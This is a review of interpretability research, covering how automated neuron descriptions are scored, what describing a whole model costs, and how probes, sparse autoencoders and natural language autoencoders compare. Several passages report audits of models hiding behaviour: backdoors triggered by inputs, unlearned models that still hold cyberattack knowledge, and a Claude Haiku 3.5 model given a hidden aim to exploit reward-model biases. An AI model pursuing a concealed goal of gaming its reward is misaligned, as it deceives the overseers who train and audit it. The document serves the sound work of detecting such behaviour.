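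Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features, with less feature splitting, in which one concept splits into several narrower features. The method's advantage is that the pieces are parts of the model's own weights, while a transcoder is a separate network that imitates the model. The researchers could edit the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times larger than the model they studied, so it isn't clear how well the method scales.

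### Better tests

Studies of scoring methods by van der Ben, Oikarinen, Xupeng Chen and their colleagues suggest that researchers should instead prioritise making scores more reliable. If a new sample of excerpts can change a unit's score more than a new explainer does, a group may work for months on an improvement that its test can't detect. It may also choose a worse method because that method scores higher.

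Korznikov and colleagues show why tests with known answers are useful. They trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from a known set of features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features, so an average explanation score over the features an autoencoder found would not show how many it had missed.

Repairing a test usually takes less work than training a new explainer or dictionary, because researchers can often rescore existing descriptions. The repair also improves every later comparison. But it doesn't improve the descriptions themselves, and the known biases tend to make scores too high, so fixing them could lower scores without showing whether weak explainers or uninterpretable units are the cause.

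### What the work costs

The table compares the work for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons and twice as many neuron poles. The human rate comes from Transluce's expert, who took just under four minutes per neuron. The agent's rate of ten minutes is an assumption.

| Task | Amount of work |
|---|---|
| Describe every neuron pole with a trained explainer | 917,504 descriptions |
| Describe every neuron pole by hand, at four minutes each | 61,000 hours |
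| Investigate every neuron pole with an agent, at ten minutes each | 153,000 hours |
| Investigate one 257-neuron circuit with an agent, at ten minutes each | 43 hours |
| Train a dictionary of 131,000 features for each of the 32 layers | 34 billion new parameters |

One person would need about 30 years to do this work by hand. A thousand agents working in parallel could finish in about a week, though each would use far more computation than a single description needs. Transluce's explainer would produce 23 million candidate descriptions if it wrote 25 for every pole, as it did in its comparison with the expert. Describing a whole model therefore requires an explainer that uses little computation, while an agent may be practical for the few hundred neurons in a circuit.

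Experiments on every neuron are feasible if they are simple enough. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. An agent, by contrast, would have to run several experiments per neuron and choose each one based on the result of the last.

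The dictionaries in the table would have about four times as many parameters as the model they explain. Training them also requires running that model on a large amount of text to collect activations. Most of this work has to be repeated for a new model, because a dictionary feature is a direction in the activation space of one layer, and the same direction means nothing in a model with different weights.

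Explainers that read excerpts don't have this problem. They receive text and one activation per token for any kind of unit, so the same explainer can describe neurons, dictionary features or pieces of a weight matrix. A better explainer can also redescribe units from older studies. This advantage is smaller for explainers that read a unit's direction instead of excerpts, since they have to learn how a particular model represents concepts.

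Researchers can also study neurons without a dictionary, and neurons keep their positions when a developer fine-tunes a model. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

### Usefulness as a separate test

A unit can have an accurate description without being useful for anything. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. The alternative was a linear probe, which learns a direction w and an offset b from labelled examples:

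p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's activation vector, σ is the logistic function, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The probes performed better and required few resources. Smith and colleagues then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also based that decision on failures in other applications, such as removing knowledge from a model, and on known faults, such as concepts missing from dictionaries.

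Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods could do about as well. In a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

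Features with high explanation scores can still make a poor detector. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of harmful request and a dictionary has a feature for eight of them. Each feature fires only on its own kind and has a description that predicts its activity perfectly, so the average score is 1. A detector that uses all eight features still misses a fifth of the harmful requests. A probe that catches 95 percent with as few false alarms is more useful, even if no short description predicts its activity well.

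Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. But a probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. Dictionary features and neurons could still be better for discovering behaviour that nobody has labelled.

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors and as tools for discovery. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promoted. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model's activations steered its behaviour about as well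 as trained methods did.

They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model, such as backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. These results are a practical argument for neurons that doesn't depend on a high average explanation score. A description that leads to the right neuron can help an auditor even if it predicts the neuron's activity only moderately well.

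Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that they examined 23 public models after unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most questions the original model had got right.

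This count didn't depend on the neurons, but they helped explain it. The unlearning methods that did best on the standard test made certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, and these neurons disrupted the model's answers. In some models, restoring a small group of changed neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

### Describing a whole activation

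Another approach avoids choosing units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the model's whole activation vector at one token. Their system has two language models. The verbaliser turns the vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises

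loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The share of the variance in activations that the system recovers is similar to an explanation score. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after both models had trained on summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

Anthropic compared the natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model. The model's hidden aim was to exploit known biases in the reward model that grades answers during training. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify this aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those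 habits.

This approach loses some advantages of studying units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and the verbaliser may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Its texts also describe one layer at one point, and don't show how the model combines information across layers or what algorithm it follows.

The texts also often contain false details. One, about a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Reconstruction scores improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, especially themes that recurred over several tokens.

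Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors (576 processor-hours). The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Running a probe or sparse autoencoder on every token takes much less compute, so either may be better for continuous monitoring.

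### How to divide the effort

Since the main cause of low scores is uncertain, there is a good case for funding several approaches. Gains from a single approach also tend to shrink with further effort, as they did when Transluce added more candidate descriptions. Goodfire already works on both parameter decomposition and agents for neurons, and Anthropic has published work on dictionary features, neurons and whole activations.

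Basic repairs to the tests should come early, because they take little effort and other comparisons depend on them. Agents are a good next step, starting with samples of units and with circuits that matter for a particular behaviour. Lessons from building agents will still be useful if researchers later switch to different units. Work on cleaner units takes longer and may fail on large models, but if most current units have no short description, no explainer can substitute for that work.

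Some of the effort should also go to studying how units work together, because accurate descriptions of single neurons would not reveal the harmful combinations that worry Nanda. Weight-sparse models and parameter decomposition address this more directly than a list of descriptions, because they are also meant to show how the parts interact.

New results should change this division. If agents greatly raised the scores for GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored poorly in 2023, with the same scorer and length limit, work on explainers would deserve a larger share. If agents could describe difficult artificial units but made little progress on real neurons, a larger share should go to work on cleaner units. A working bridge between a weight-sparse model and a large dense one would also justify more work on cleaner units, since it would show that the method can explain models people use.

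Scoring should get more research effort if scorers often fail even when given correct descriptions of artificial units. A group that mainly wants practical safety tools should give more weight to results on real tasks than to any of these scores. If probes keep performing best where labels exist, and simply questioning the model reveals hidden behaviours as well as examining neurons or dictionary features does, such a group would have little reason to describe every unit.
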